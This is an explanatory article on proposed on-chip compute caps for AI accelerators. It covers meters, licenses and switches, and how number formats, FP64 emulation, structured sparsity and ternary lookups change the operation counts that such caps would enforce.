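# On-chip operation counters and compute caps for AI accelerators

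## What would it mean for an AI chip to count and cap its own work?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of training and running AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A proposed on-chip compute cap would add a counter that keeps a running total of the chip's arithmetic and a mechanism that stops or slows the chip when the total reaches a limit. The proposal belongs to compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through the supply and use of computing hardware. Its advocates reason that the most capable models take enormous amounts of arithmetic to train, so limiting arithmetic roughly limits which models anyone can train.

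Some laws already use operation totals. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. But regulators get these totals from developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no jurisdiction with an independent technical way to check them. With a cap, the chip itself would count operations and enforce the limit.

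### What the chip does in a clock cycle

When a chip multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) by a matrix with columns (7, 9, 11) and (8, 10, 12), it pairs the first row with the first column to get the top-left entry of the product, 1 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 11 = 58. It starts a running sum at zero, adds 1 × 7 to reach 7, adds 2 × 9 to reach 25, and adds 3 × 11 to reach 58. Each of these three steps is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. The product has four entries (58, 64, 139 and 154) and each takes three steps, so the whole product takes 12 multiply-accumulates.

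In general, an M by K matrix times a K by N matrix has M × N entries in its answer, and each entry takes K steps. That makes MNK multiply-accumulates. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts each of them as two operations, which gives the standard formula of 2MNK operations, or 24 for the example above. (A purist could object that adding the first product to zero is not real work, which would bring the example down to 20. The convention ignores this, and for large K it hardly matters.)

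Real models use much larger matrices. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. An accelerator does this quickly by performing many multiply-accumulates in parallel on every clock cycle. NVIDIA's chips do this in tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of matrices. The web note *peak flops* gives figures for the H100, a widely used data-center GPU, with 16-bit numbers. Each of the chip's 528 tensor cores does 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle, at two operations each, for a total of 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip does about 989 trillion operations per second, and the 8,192-wide multiplication takes just over a millisecond. Google's chips have a different layout but do the same kind of work. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* page describes a matrix unit that performs about 16,000 multiply-accumulates per cycle.

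These are peak rates, and real programs fall short of them. An H100 running at its peak for a year would do about 3.1 × 10²² operations, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take one chip about 320 years. Developers instead spread such a run over thousands of chips, which greatly affects what a cap on one chip can do.

The hardware can also execute more operations than the formula, 2MNK, gives. GPUs divide the output matrix into rectangular tiles and compute every tile in full, even when only a small part of it holds useful data. In an NVIDIA example with 128-by-128 tiles, a matrix that needs only 0.39% more arithmetic than one that fits the tiles exactly makes the chip execute 1.5 times as many operations. A meter attached to the arithmetic units could then record about 50% more operations than a developer calculates from the formula, even if the meter is accurate and the developer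 is honest.

### The parts of a cap

Any cap needs four parts:

- a meter, which measures work as the chip does it;
- a memory, which holds the total, including while the power is off;
- a rule, which compares the total with a limit;
- a switch, which acts on the chip when the total reaches the limit.

Accelerators already have performance counters, which resemble the meter. These registers tally events such as executed instructions so that programmers can tune their software. But users can reset them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a limit can't rely on them. For the memory, the paper proposes a monotonic counter, which can only count up and keeps its value when the chip loses power. The rule is the simplest part because it only compares two numbers, but those numbers and the circuit that compares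 them still need protection. The switch could shut the chip down completely or leave it running slowly. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organization RAND in which a GPU without valid permission falls back to 1% of its computing performance.

O'Gara and colleagues use a three-part division from RAND: licenses, meters and throttling actions. A license is a cryptographically signed message that permits a chip to do a certain amount of work. In the four-part scheme, it is an input to the rule because it raises the limit. That scheme treats memory as a separate part because an attacker can target it separately. Someone who cannot tamper with the meter might still cut the power before the chip has saved its latest total. An attacker could also forge a license, or bypass the switch so that the chip keeps running past its limit. A cap is only as good as the weakest of the four parts,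 so an accurate meter doesn't help if the owner can disable the switch.

### Lifetime, per-period and refillable caps

T is the total work a chip has done since it left the factory, and L is the limit at which the switch acts. T can only increase, so kinds of cap differ in whether L can change and, if so, what changes it.

Under a lifetime cap, L is fixed. A manufacturer might set it at 10²² operations, which an H100 running at its peak rate would use up in about 117 days. The chip would then permanently stop or run slowly. It can enforce this cap without a clock or contact with anyone.

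A per-period cap limits how much work the chip can do in a set period, such as a month. At the start of each month, the chip sets L to its current total plus the monthly quota, so unused quota from March does not carry over to April. The chip therefore needs a trustworthy way to tell when a month has passed, since an owner who could speed up its clock would get each new quota early.

With a refillable cap, L rises only when the chip receives a valid license. The gap between L and T is the chip's allowance, the work it may still do before it needs new permission. The chip must be able to check signatures, and an outside body must issue the licenses. Designers can also combine types of cap. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a real-time clock could make licenses expire, so that an owner could not stockpile them and use them all at once.

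The choice between a fixed lifetime cap and a refillable one also affects policy. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less arithmetic, so a limit that is strict when a chip is made may be too loose three years later. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want regulators to be able to revise compute thresholds quickly. A lifetime cap fixed at manufacture makes that difficult. A refillable cap makes it easier, because the issuer can grant smaller allowances, but somebody has to run a licensing system for as long as the chips remain in use.

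### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and asked for proposals for hardware that would create "the ability to limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models". Chips with such a feature might be exempt from the controls.

Two reports in 2024 gave the idea much of its present form. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the first, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It sketches a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and any operating license the rules required was up to date. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically. Knight (2024), who covered the report for Wired, pointed out that whoever issues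 the licenses could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew them.

The second report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, goes beyond permissions that expire and explicitly describes counting a chip's work. They listed quantities that a license could limit, including multiply-accumulates, energy, running time and data moved to and from memory. They noted that the H100's existing counters could be used for this if designers added logic to enforce the license's maximum. In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* described a license that is "used up" as the chip performs operations, after which the chip throttles or turns off. James Petrie worked out such licenses in much more detail, first in a 2024 design for firmware and later in one that spreads thousands of small security blocks across a chip.

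The phrase "tamper-proof FLOP caps" comes from a paper that Al Ramiah and colleagues first posted in June 2025. Most of them are independent researchers, and one works at the campaign group PauseAI. They want a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt the training of dangerously powerful models worldwide. They propose a simple cap that would monitor how many FLOP a chip has performed and automatically shut it down or block further operations at a set threshold. Manufacturers could build the monitoring into new chips or attach secure modules to existing ones. An international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set the thresholds, certify the hardware designs and approve firmware updates so that nobody could weaken the cap with a patch.

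For a tamper-resistant version, they draw on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, a concept from Petrie and other researchers. A flexHEG seals the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor that monitors its instructions and data. The supervising processors would also exchange receipts. Each receipt would accompany an intermediate result of training and record how much computation had gone into it. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the start and add them up to find the total computation behind a finished model. This total differs from T above, which counts all the work a single chip does, because it includes only the work behind one model, across however many chips were used.

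The difference matters because a developer could get around caps on individual chips by dividing a big run into pieces small enough that no chip reaches its limit, a weakness that Al Ramiah and colleagues concede. Suppose each chip is capped at 10²¹ operations and the run needs 10²⁵. Divided evenly over 5,000 chips, the run needs 2 × 10²¹ operations from each, so all of them stop halfway. Over 20,000 chips, it needs 5 × 10²⁰ from each, which is only half the cap. They call for verification coordinated across many systems, and possibly for central license servers or limits on cluster size. They are doubtful about cluster limits, since researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that training can be spread out with about a hundredth of the communication bandwidth it used to need.

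They rate FLOP caps as highly tamper-resistant but difficult to implement, with several years of research still needed, because the caps depend on flexHEGs, which do not yet exist. They think licensing through firmware could be ready within a year, but they rate its tamper resistance as low.

### Why put the limit on the chip?

A local limit is attractive mainly because the chip applies the rule itself. Under a reporting scheme, a developer has to hand over records of its chips' activity, which may reveal trade secrets or, in a military data center, more sensitive information. O'Gara and colleagues argue that enforcing rules on the chip reduces the need to share such data and prevents violations that a reporting scheme could only punish afterwards. With a lifetime or per-period cap, usage records can stay on site. A refillable cap does require some contact with a license issuer, who learns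 something from each request, but the license can arrive on physical media, so the scheme also works in data centers with no internet connection.

The Clipper chip gives advocates a reason to stress that a cap need not report anything. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment, with a built-in back door for government agencies, and opposition over privacy and security flaws kept it from wide adoption. A cap that reports nothing avoids the surveillance objection, but people may still worry about control, because whoever sets the limit decides how much computing others may do.

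The remedies for splitting also reduce privacy. Somebody has to combine information from all 20,000 chips, through receipts, inspections or a central record of licenses, to notice that they are working on one model. The privacy argument is therefore strongest for the simple per-chip cap, which is also the easiest version to defeat by splitting.

No deployed accelerator was publicly known to do any of this as of April 2026. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, published that month, classed on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The closest commercial product is probably Intel On Demand, which sells licenses that unlock features of certain Intel processors. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a license, but it does not cap the total arithmetic a chip performs.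 CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build its hardened security module, and Ansari allows another four years for chips with such mechanisms to become widespread.

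## What is one operation when number formats differ?

The formula 2MNK gives the same number of operations for a matrix multiplication whether each number takes up 64 bits or four. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, for example, takes 4,096³ multiply-accumulates, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations, in any format. Yet a recent GPU can do it up to four times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, though the result is less accurate. Anyone who writes a cap in operations has to decide whether the 4-bit and 16-bit versions should count equally toward it.

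### From 64 bits down to 4

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several bits hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold its digits. FP16 gives the exponent five bits and the digits ten, and an implied leading 1 brings its precision to 11 bits. BF16, which is also 16 bits long, moves three bits from the digits to the exponent, so it has the range of FP32 but only 8 bits of precision. The four-bit format FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Integer formats have no exponent and hold whole numbers, which in INT8 range from −128 to 127.

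The table gives the precision, range and peak rates of floating-point formats on the GB200, a data-center GPU from Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100. The precision and range come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), and the peak rates come from *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026).

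| Format | Bits | Bits of precision | Largest value | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 53 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 40 |
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 80 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 65,504 | 2,500 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2,500 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 8 | 4 | 448 | 5,000 |
| INT8 | 8 | 7 | 127 | 5,000 |
| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10,000 |

Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the rate because the wires and registers that bring one 16-bit number to a multiplier can bring two 8-bit numbers instead. The multipliers themselves shrink even faster. In binary long multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other, so an FP16 multiplier has to form 11 × 11 = 121 one-bit products, an FP8 multiplier 16 and an FP4 multiplier 4. (The big jump between FP32 and FP16 has another cause: FP32 arithmetic runs on the GPU's ordinary cores,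 and FP16 arithmetic on its tensor cores.)

Halving the number of bits in a format doesn't always double its speed. On the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8, and INT8 has dropped from 5,000 trillion operations per second to 166 trillion. On Rubin, the next generation, FP8 runs more than four times as fast as FP16. So no fixed conversion rate between formats will fit every chip.

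### Two formats inside one instruction

Tensor cores multiply and add in different formats. An FP16 instruction multiplies 16-bit numbers but usually adds the products to a 32-bit running sum, because a 16-bit sum would become too coarse to register small additions. FP8 products are also added in FP32, and INT8 products in a 32-bit integer. So half of the 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations in an FP16 matrix multiplication are additions at higher precision. The industry labels all of these operations by the format of the inputs. A legal limit on "FP16 operations" would need to specify this convention, or a developer could reasonably count only the multiplications and report half as many.

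Khattak and Mikaitis model the tensor core of the A100, the predecessor of the H100, as adding eight FP16 products and the running sum together and rounding once at the end, rather than performing each addition separately. It therefore computes each entry of the example's answer in 512 steps, although the formula gives 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. Counting two operations per multiply-accumulate is a convention, and a meter would have to apply it by multiplying the number of instructions by the number of operations each one represents.

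### The same multiplication in five versions

An H100 does 540,672 FP16 operations in a fully busy cycle, so the example takes about 254,200 cycles. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) lists 148 processor blocks for the GB200, each doing 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle, for a total of 1,212,416 per cycle. The other rows follow from the doubling.

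| Chip and format | Operations | Fully busy cycles | Time at peak rate | Size of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 254,200 | 139 µs | 67 MB |
| H100, FP8 | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 127,100 | 69 µs | 34 MB |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 113,360 | 55 µs | 67 MB |
| GB200, FP8 | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 56,680 | 27 µs | 34 MB |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.37 × 10¹¹ | 28,340 | 14 µs | 19 MB |

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's way of using FP4 numbers with shared scale factors. The GB200 feeds 19.4 million bits into its multipliers per busy cycle in every format here. Counting busy cycles on this chip therefore in effect counts bits, whereas an operation count does not reflect how many bits each operation uses.

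An operation counter would therefore record 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations in every row, while a counter of tensor-active cycles would record nine times as many cycles in the first row as in the last. NVIDIA's GPUs already have a tensor-active cycle counter, which Pedersen and colleagues describe as independent of number format. If a regulator converted its reading to operations at the GB200's FP16 rate, the NVFP4 job would appear as 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, a quarter of the true figure.

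Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 but switched to BF16 alone during debugging. Each GPU did about as many operations per second in both modes, but its tensor cores were busy for a larger share of the time in BF16. The BF16 mode would therefore have used up an allowance of tensor-active cycles faster than the mixed mode, but an allowance of operations at about the same rate.

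In principle, a chip can reach an operation cap much sooner with 4-bit arithmetic than with 16-bit arithmetic. A GB200 at its peak rate would reach a lifetime cap of 10²² operations in 46 days of FP16 work or 12 days of NVFP4 work. Weighting each operation by its bit length would make these times equal. The measured speedup is somewhat less than fourfold. For matrices at least 4,096 wide, Pedersen and colleagues found that NVFP4 multiplication was about 3.4 times as fast as BF16, and they attribute part of the shortfall to the scale factors.

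### Block scaling adds a little uncounted arithmetic

The largest number FP4 can represent is 6, so software has to scale numbers before storing them. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two common methods. NVFP4 divides a matrix into blocks of 16 numbers and gives each block an FP8 scale factor, with one more FP32 factor for the whole matrix. MXFP4, an open industry format, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors.

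Suppose the largest number in a block is 12. Dividing by a scale factor of 2 turns it into 6. A value of 4.4 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2, and the chip later reads it back as 4. A value of 0.3 becomes 0.15, which rounds to zero. Including the blocks' scale factors, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number and MXFP4 takes 4.25.

The tensor core multiplies the two blocks entry by entry, adds up the products, multiplies that partial sum by the two blocks' scale factors and adds the result to an FP32 running sum. In the example, each entry of the answer combines 256 pairs of blocks. If scaling each pair takes two multiplications, 2MNK leaves out about 8.6 × 10⁹ multiplications, or 6% of the total. MXFP4 needs half as many scaling multiplications, and because its scale factors are powers of two, each one only means adding to an exponent. A naive counter slightly understates the work in both formats.

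Software also does work outside the multiplication. It has to find the largest value in each block, divide and round, and for NVFP4's matrix-wide factor it may have to read the whole matrix an extra time. A meter on the tensor cores would count none of this. Training recipes also multiply small groups of numbers by a fixed matrix (a Hadamard matrix) to spread out unusually large values. For each input it is applied to, this step adds 0.4% to the example's operations with groups of 16 and 3% with groups of 128. If the software runs this step on the tensor cores, the counter includes it, but a developer's formula probably doesn't. These errors are all small enough to be acceptable for a cap.

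### Emulation can multiply the count by 37

Scientific programs often need FP32 or FP64 answers, but most of the capacity of new chips is in short formats. To use that capacity, libraries split each long number into several short ones, multiply the pieces on the tensor cores and combine the results. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for the company's standard matrix library, describes a method for FP32 called BF16x9. An FP32 number has 24 bits of precision and a BF16 number has 8, so three BF16 numbers can represent it exactly. Multiplying two FP32 numbers this way takes nine BF16 products.

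The example then becomes nine BF16 matrix multiplications, and a naive counter records 1.24 × 10¹² operations, nine times the useful work. The nine multiplications are still faster, taking about 0.5 milliseconds at the GB200's peak rates, compared with 1.7 milliseconds for a native FP32 multiplication. But the native multiplication runs on the ordinary cores, so a meter on the tensor cores would record nothing. The same FP32 job could therefore register as zero or as nine times its nominal size, depending on a library setting that users can change without editing their code.

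Ootomo and Yokota (2022), in *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, matched FP32 accuracy on an A100 by replacing each FP32 product with three FP16 products. Their method ran at up to 51 trillion operations per second, while the chip's native FP32 peak is 19.5 trillion. Matrix instructions also don't always use the tensor cores. Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks*, describe one that GPUs of the A100's generation execute on their ordinary cores, about ten times slower than a programmer would expect.

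FP64 takes many more pieces. NVIDIA's library uses the Ozaki scheme, which cuts each number into 8-bit integer slices and needs seven of them for 55 bits of precision. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes 49 products, or 28 if the software skips the pairs that are too small to matter. These are integer operations, so a meter that counts only floating-point operations would record none of them. A meter that counts every tensor-core operation would record 28 to 49 times the useful work.

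A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders. For example, to multiply 23 by 31, we can divide each by 9, 10 and 11. The remainders are 5, 3 and 1 for 23, and 4, 1 and 9 for 31. Multiplying these in pairs gives 20, 3 and 9, and dividing those by 9, 10 and 11 respectively leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 9. The only whole number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) with those remainders is 713, which is 23 × 31. This replaces one large multiplication with three small ones, and the same method works on whole matrices.

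Uchino and colleagues adapted this method to FP8 tensor cores. They use 12 divisors, and each requires three FP8 matrix multiplications because the remainders are too long for a single FP8 number. The more accurate mode adds one multiplication, for a total of 37. The chip then performs 5.1 × 10¹² FP8 operations for what the user sees as 1.37 × 10¹¹ FP64 operations. This count excludes computing the remainders, which runs on other parts of the GPU. For that step, *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a figure of 16 instructions per divisor for each input number, or about 6.4 billion instructions for the example if the software converts each input once.

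Emulated FP64 is likely to become routine. Matsuoka notes that NVIDIA advertises about 200 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second for Rubin, compared with a native peak of 33 trillion. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) describes how to get FP64 results without any FP64 instructions, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends the approach to 4-bit hardware.

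The count can also depend on the data. According to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, cuBLAS examines the numbers in an FP64 job, works out how many bits the job needs, and uses native arithmetic when emulation wouldn't help. Two matrix multiplications of the same size may therefore add very different amounts to a chip's total.

Overcounting would mostly hurt scientists, who would use up their allowances dozens of times faster than their useful work warrants. An issuer could discount emulated work, but the tensor cores execute the same FP8 instructions for emulation and for training an AI model, so a developer could try to pass off training as emulation.

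### Arithmetic without multiplication

Some neural networks restrict every weight, a number the model learns in training, to −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying an input by such a ternary weight means subtracting the input, skipping it or adding it. If one matrix in the example holds ternary weights, its 69 billion multiplications are no longer needed and at most 69 billion additions remain.

The count depends on which cores run those additions. NVIDIA's tensor cores have no ternary format, so software that uses them has to store the weights in a longer format and multiply as usual. The counter then records the full 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations, at least twice what the network needs. If the additions run on ordinary cores, a counter that covers only tensor cores records zero, as does one that covers only multiplications.

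Table lookups can cut the count further. Four ternary weights have only 81 possible combinations, so a program can take four inputs, precompute all 81 possible sums and store them in a table. For each column of weights, it then looks up one sum and adds it to a running total instead of doing four multiply-accumulates. The example then takes about 1.75 × 10¹⁰ additions, including those that build the tables, or 13% of the standard count. The usual definition of an operation excludes lookups, so a naive counter would badly understate how much computing the chip had done.

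Getting around a cap this way on a GPU would currently give up most of the chip's speed. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, the ordinary cores of an H100 do 256 FP32 operations per cycle in each processor block, against 4,096 FP16 operations on the tensor cores. A chip built around adders or lookup tables wouldn't lose speed this way. Ternary weights also don't remove all the multiplication from training. Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of equal size, and the one that calculates how to change the weights multiplies the layer's inputs by error signals, not by weights, so a third of the layer's arithmetic would still need real multiplication.

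### Do equal counts buy equal models?

A cap that counts each operation equally, whatever its number format, makes sense if a model trained in a short format is about as good as one trained with the same number of operations in a long format. The usual test compares the short-format model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training text, with that of an otherwise identical model trained in BF16.

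FP8 passes this test in most published trials. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) describes a 16-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens (word fragments), whose final loss came within 0.1% of BF16's. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) shows nearly identical loss curves for another 16-billion-parameter model over 200 billion tokens. But when training of the open model *Apertus* (2025) switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, it ran 26% faster until the loss rose substantially after another 300 billion tokens, and the developers switched back. They later made FP8 training stable by changing the network's design.

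Four-bit training is newer, and the gaps are larger. NVIDIA's main test, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, used FP8 as the reference. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on a shorter run, and *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of earlier recipes. The largest run trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), an NVIDIA model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token.

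| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above reference with NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly over 1.5% (reference: FP8) |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 1.34% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |
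| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% |

The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found the same trend within one family, with a gap under 1% at 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% at 8 billion. The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is weaker evidence than the others because NVIDIA took three checkpoints from the 4-bit run, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared the losses, rather than training a second copy entirely in BF16. Training in BF16 from the start might have produced a larger gap.

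A small difference in loss may not matter to users. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and its FP8 counterpart scored 62.62%. On coding, the model averaged 56.7% against the counterpart's 59.5%, a gap that NVIDIA suspects is partly noise.

None of these runs was purely 4-bit. The recipes usually keep about 15% of the layers in BF16, along with attention and some other sensitive parts. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short trials are weak evidence of whether a format will work for a full training run.

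Number format can change how many operations a given result takes. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports an 8-billion-parameter test in which the final loss was about 2.5% above BF16's with MXFP4 and about 1.5% above it with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens, and so about 36% more operations, to match NVFP4's loss. If each percentage point of loss always required that much extra training, Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.4% gap would correspond to about 13% more training. This rough estimate rests on a single comparison, but it suggests that an operation in NVFP4 contributes nearly as much to training as one in BF16, at least with a good recipe and a large model.

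Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about two thirds of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the law counted only 16-bit operations, most of that training would not be counted.

Developers save much less time than the peak rates suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter model, reports a gain of about 20% from NVFP4 over BF16 for the whole training process, and *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found that FP8 cut training time by 7% to 22%. Only some of the multiplications use the short format, and the rest of each training step takes as long as before. A developer who switched to 4-bit training would reach an operation cap somewhat faster, but far less than four times as fast, and with a model that is nearly as good.

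## Do skipped or avoided multiplications count?

The formula 2MNK gives the nominal count of operations in a matrix multiplication, while the executed count is the number the hardware performs. Padding and recomputation push the executed count above the nominal one. Skipping multiplications by zero, or using an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications, can bring it below. A developer with a limited allowance would want only executed operations to count against it, but a regulator may prefer the nominal count, because skipping work can leave a model about as capable as before.

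### Two zeros in every four weights

Since the A100, NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported 2:4 structured sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Suppose one row of a model's weights is (3, 0.2, −0.1, 2).

1. Software sets the two smallest weights to zero (pruning), which leaves (3, 0, 0, 2).
2. It stores only 3 and 2, each with a 2-bit index giving its position in the group, here first and fourth.
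3. To multiply the row by the column (1, 2, 3, 4), the tensor core uses the indices to select the column's first and fourth entries, 1 and 4.
4. It computes 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11 and skips the other two entries.

With a second row of weights, (0, 5, 1, 0), and a second column, (5, 6, 7, 8), the product has four entries: 11, 31, 13 and 37. The formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 operations, but the tensor core performs two multiply-accumulates per entry, or 16 operations in all.

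*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) explains that in sparse mode the multipliers cover twice the depth of the matrix (the K in 2MNK) in each cycle. They don't run any faster. NVIDIA's doubled rate for sparse work includes the multiplications by zero, according to a reply in *Dense vs Sparse Tensor Core Performance (FP16)*, a thread on the company's developer forum. On the RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, each processor block is rated at 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle for sparse work but performs only 512. A participant in the thread also quoted A100 measurements in which a dense instruction took 24.4 cycles and a sparse one covering twice the depth took 24.3.

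Sparse multiplication has its own instruction, so a meter can detect it and the meter's designers can choose either count. The A100's sparse instruction would add 4,096 operations under an executed count and 8,192 under a nominal count, which includes the skipped ones. A counter of tensor-active cycles would in effect follow the executed count, since a sparse instruction occupies the tensor cores for about as long as a dense one. A reading given as a percentage of peak depends on whether the peak is the dense or the sparse rate. One forum user couldn't get an RTX 3090's tensor reading above 50% with dense work alone, perhaps because the profiling tool used the sparse rate as the peak.

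Sparsity rarely doubles the speed in practice. Qin measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times with FP8 weights on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports speedups of up to two times on a Blackwell GPU, but only for large matrices. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) found no overall speedup on AMD's MI300A. If only executed multiplications count, though, a developer might use sparsity even where it saves no time, because it would still halve the number counted against the cap.

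### Can developers train with half the weights missing?

Pruning a finished model to the 2:4 pattern usually makes it much less accurate. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report that it cut the reasoning accuracy of the open model Qwen3 from 54% to 15%. Long retraining can restore the lost accuracy. Qin tested a 2:4 version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens. In FP8 it did about as well as the original on school math problems and processed prompts 27% faster. Even so, vLLM and LLM Compressor, two popular tools for running compressed models, dropped 2:4 support in 2026 because few people used it.

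The 2:4 pattern is harder to use during training. According to *Compression Trinity* (2026), the main reason is that the zeros have to lie along the dimension the hardware sums over, but training also multiplies by the transposed weight matrix to pass error signals backward. For example, if nonzero weights fill the first two columns of a 4 by 4 matrix and the rest are zeros, every row satisfies 2:4. After transposition, the first two rows have no zeros, so software cannot use the sparse instruction without pruning again.

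Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta tried to get around this in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) by training models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with a mixture of sparse and dense steps. They applied 2:4 sparsity to the weights of the feed-forward layers, which perform most of a large model's arithmetic, and a related format to the intermediate values. The 1-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 sparse steps and 30,000 dense steps and finished with a loss of 2.755, compared with 2.758 for fully dense training.

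The estimate of time saved comes from timings of individual multiplications, not whole runs. The reported speedup of 1.39 times for the larger model looks too high. That model's run used 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones, so if the dense baseline also ran for 48,000 steps, the speedup would be only 1.26 times even if the sparse steps took no time.

Training with 2:4 sparsity is therefore still at the research stage, and counting only executed operations would let through little extra computation today. If the method became practical, the same limit could allow runs with up to twice as many nominal operations. Counting every sparse instruction at its nominal rate would close that gap but would overcount some other work. Shao and colleagues, for example, use a milder pattern that keeps six of every eight weights. Their software rearranges each group of eight into three overlapping groups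 of four that satisfy 2:4. For each output entry, the chip then performs six multiply-accumulates per original group instead of eight, but a nominal meter would record 12, which is 50% more than for dense work.

A reasonable compromise is to count only executed operations toward the cap but keep a separate tally of sparse instructions. If developers began to train with sparse instructions, a license issuer could then count them more heavily.

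### Zeros in arbitrary places

With unstructured sparsity, zeros can fall anywhere. An ordinary tensor core multiplies them like any other number, so the nominal and executed counts agree and every multiplication counts toward the developer's cap.

On a chip built to skip every zero, however, the executed count would depend on the data. Madhyastha and colleagues found that over 90% of the intermediate values in their feed-forward layers were zero when they used squared ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. Such a chip would execute less than a tenth of the nominal operations in a matrix multiplication with those values. Two training runs with identical matrix sizes could then use up very different amounts of their allowance.

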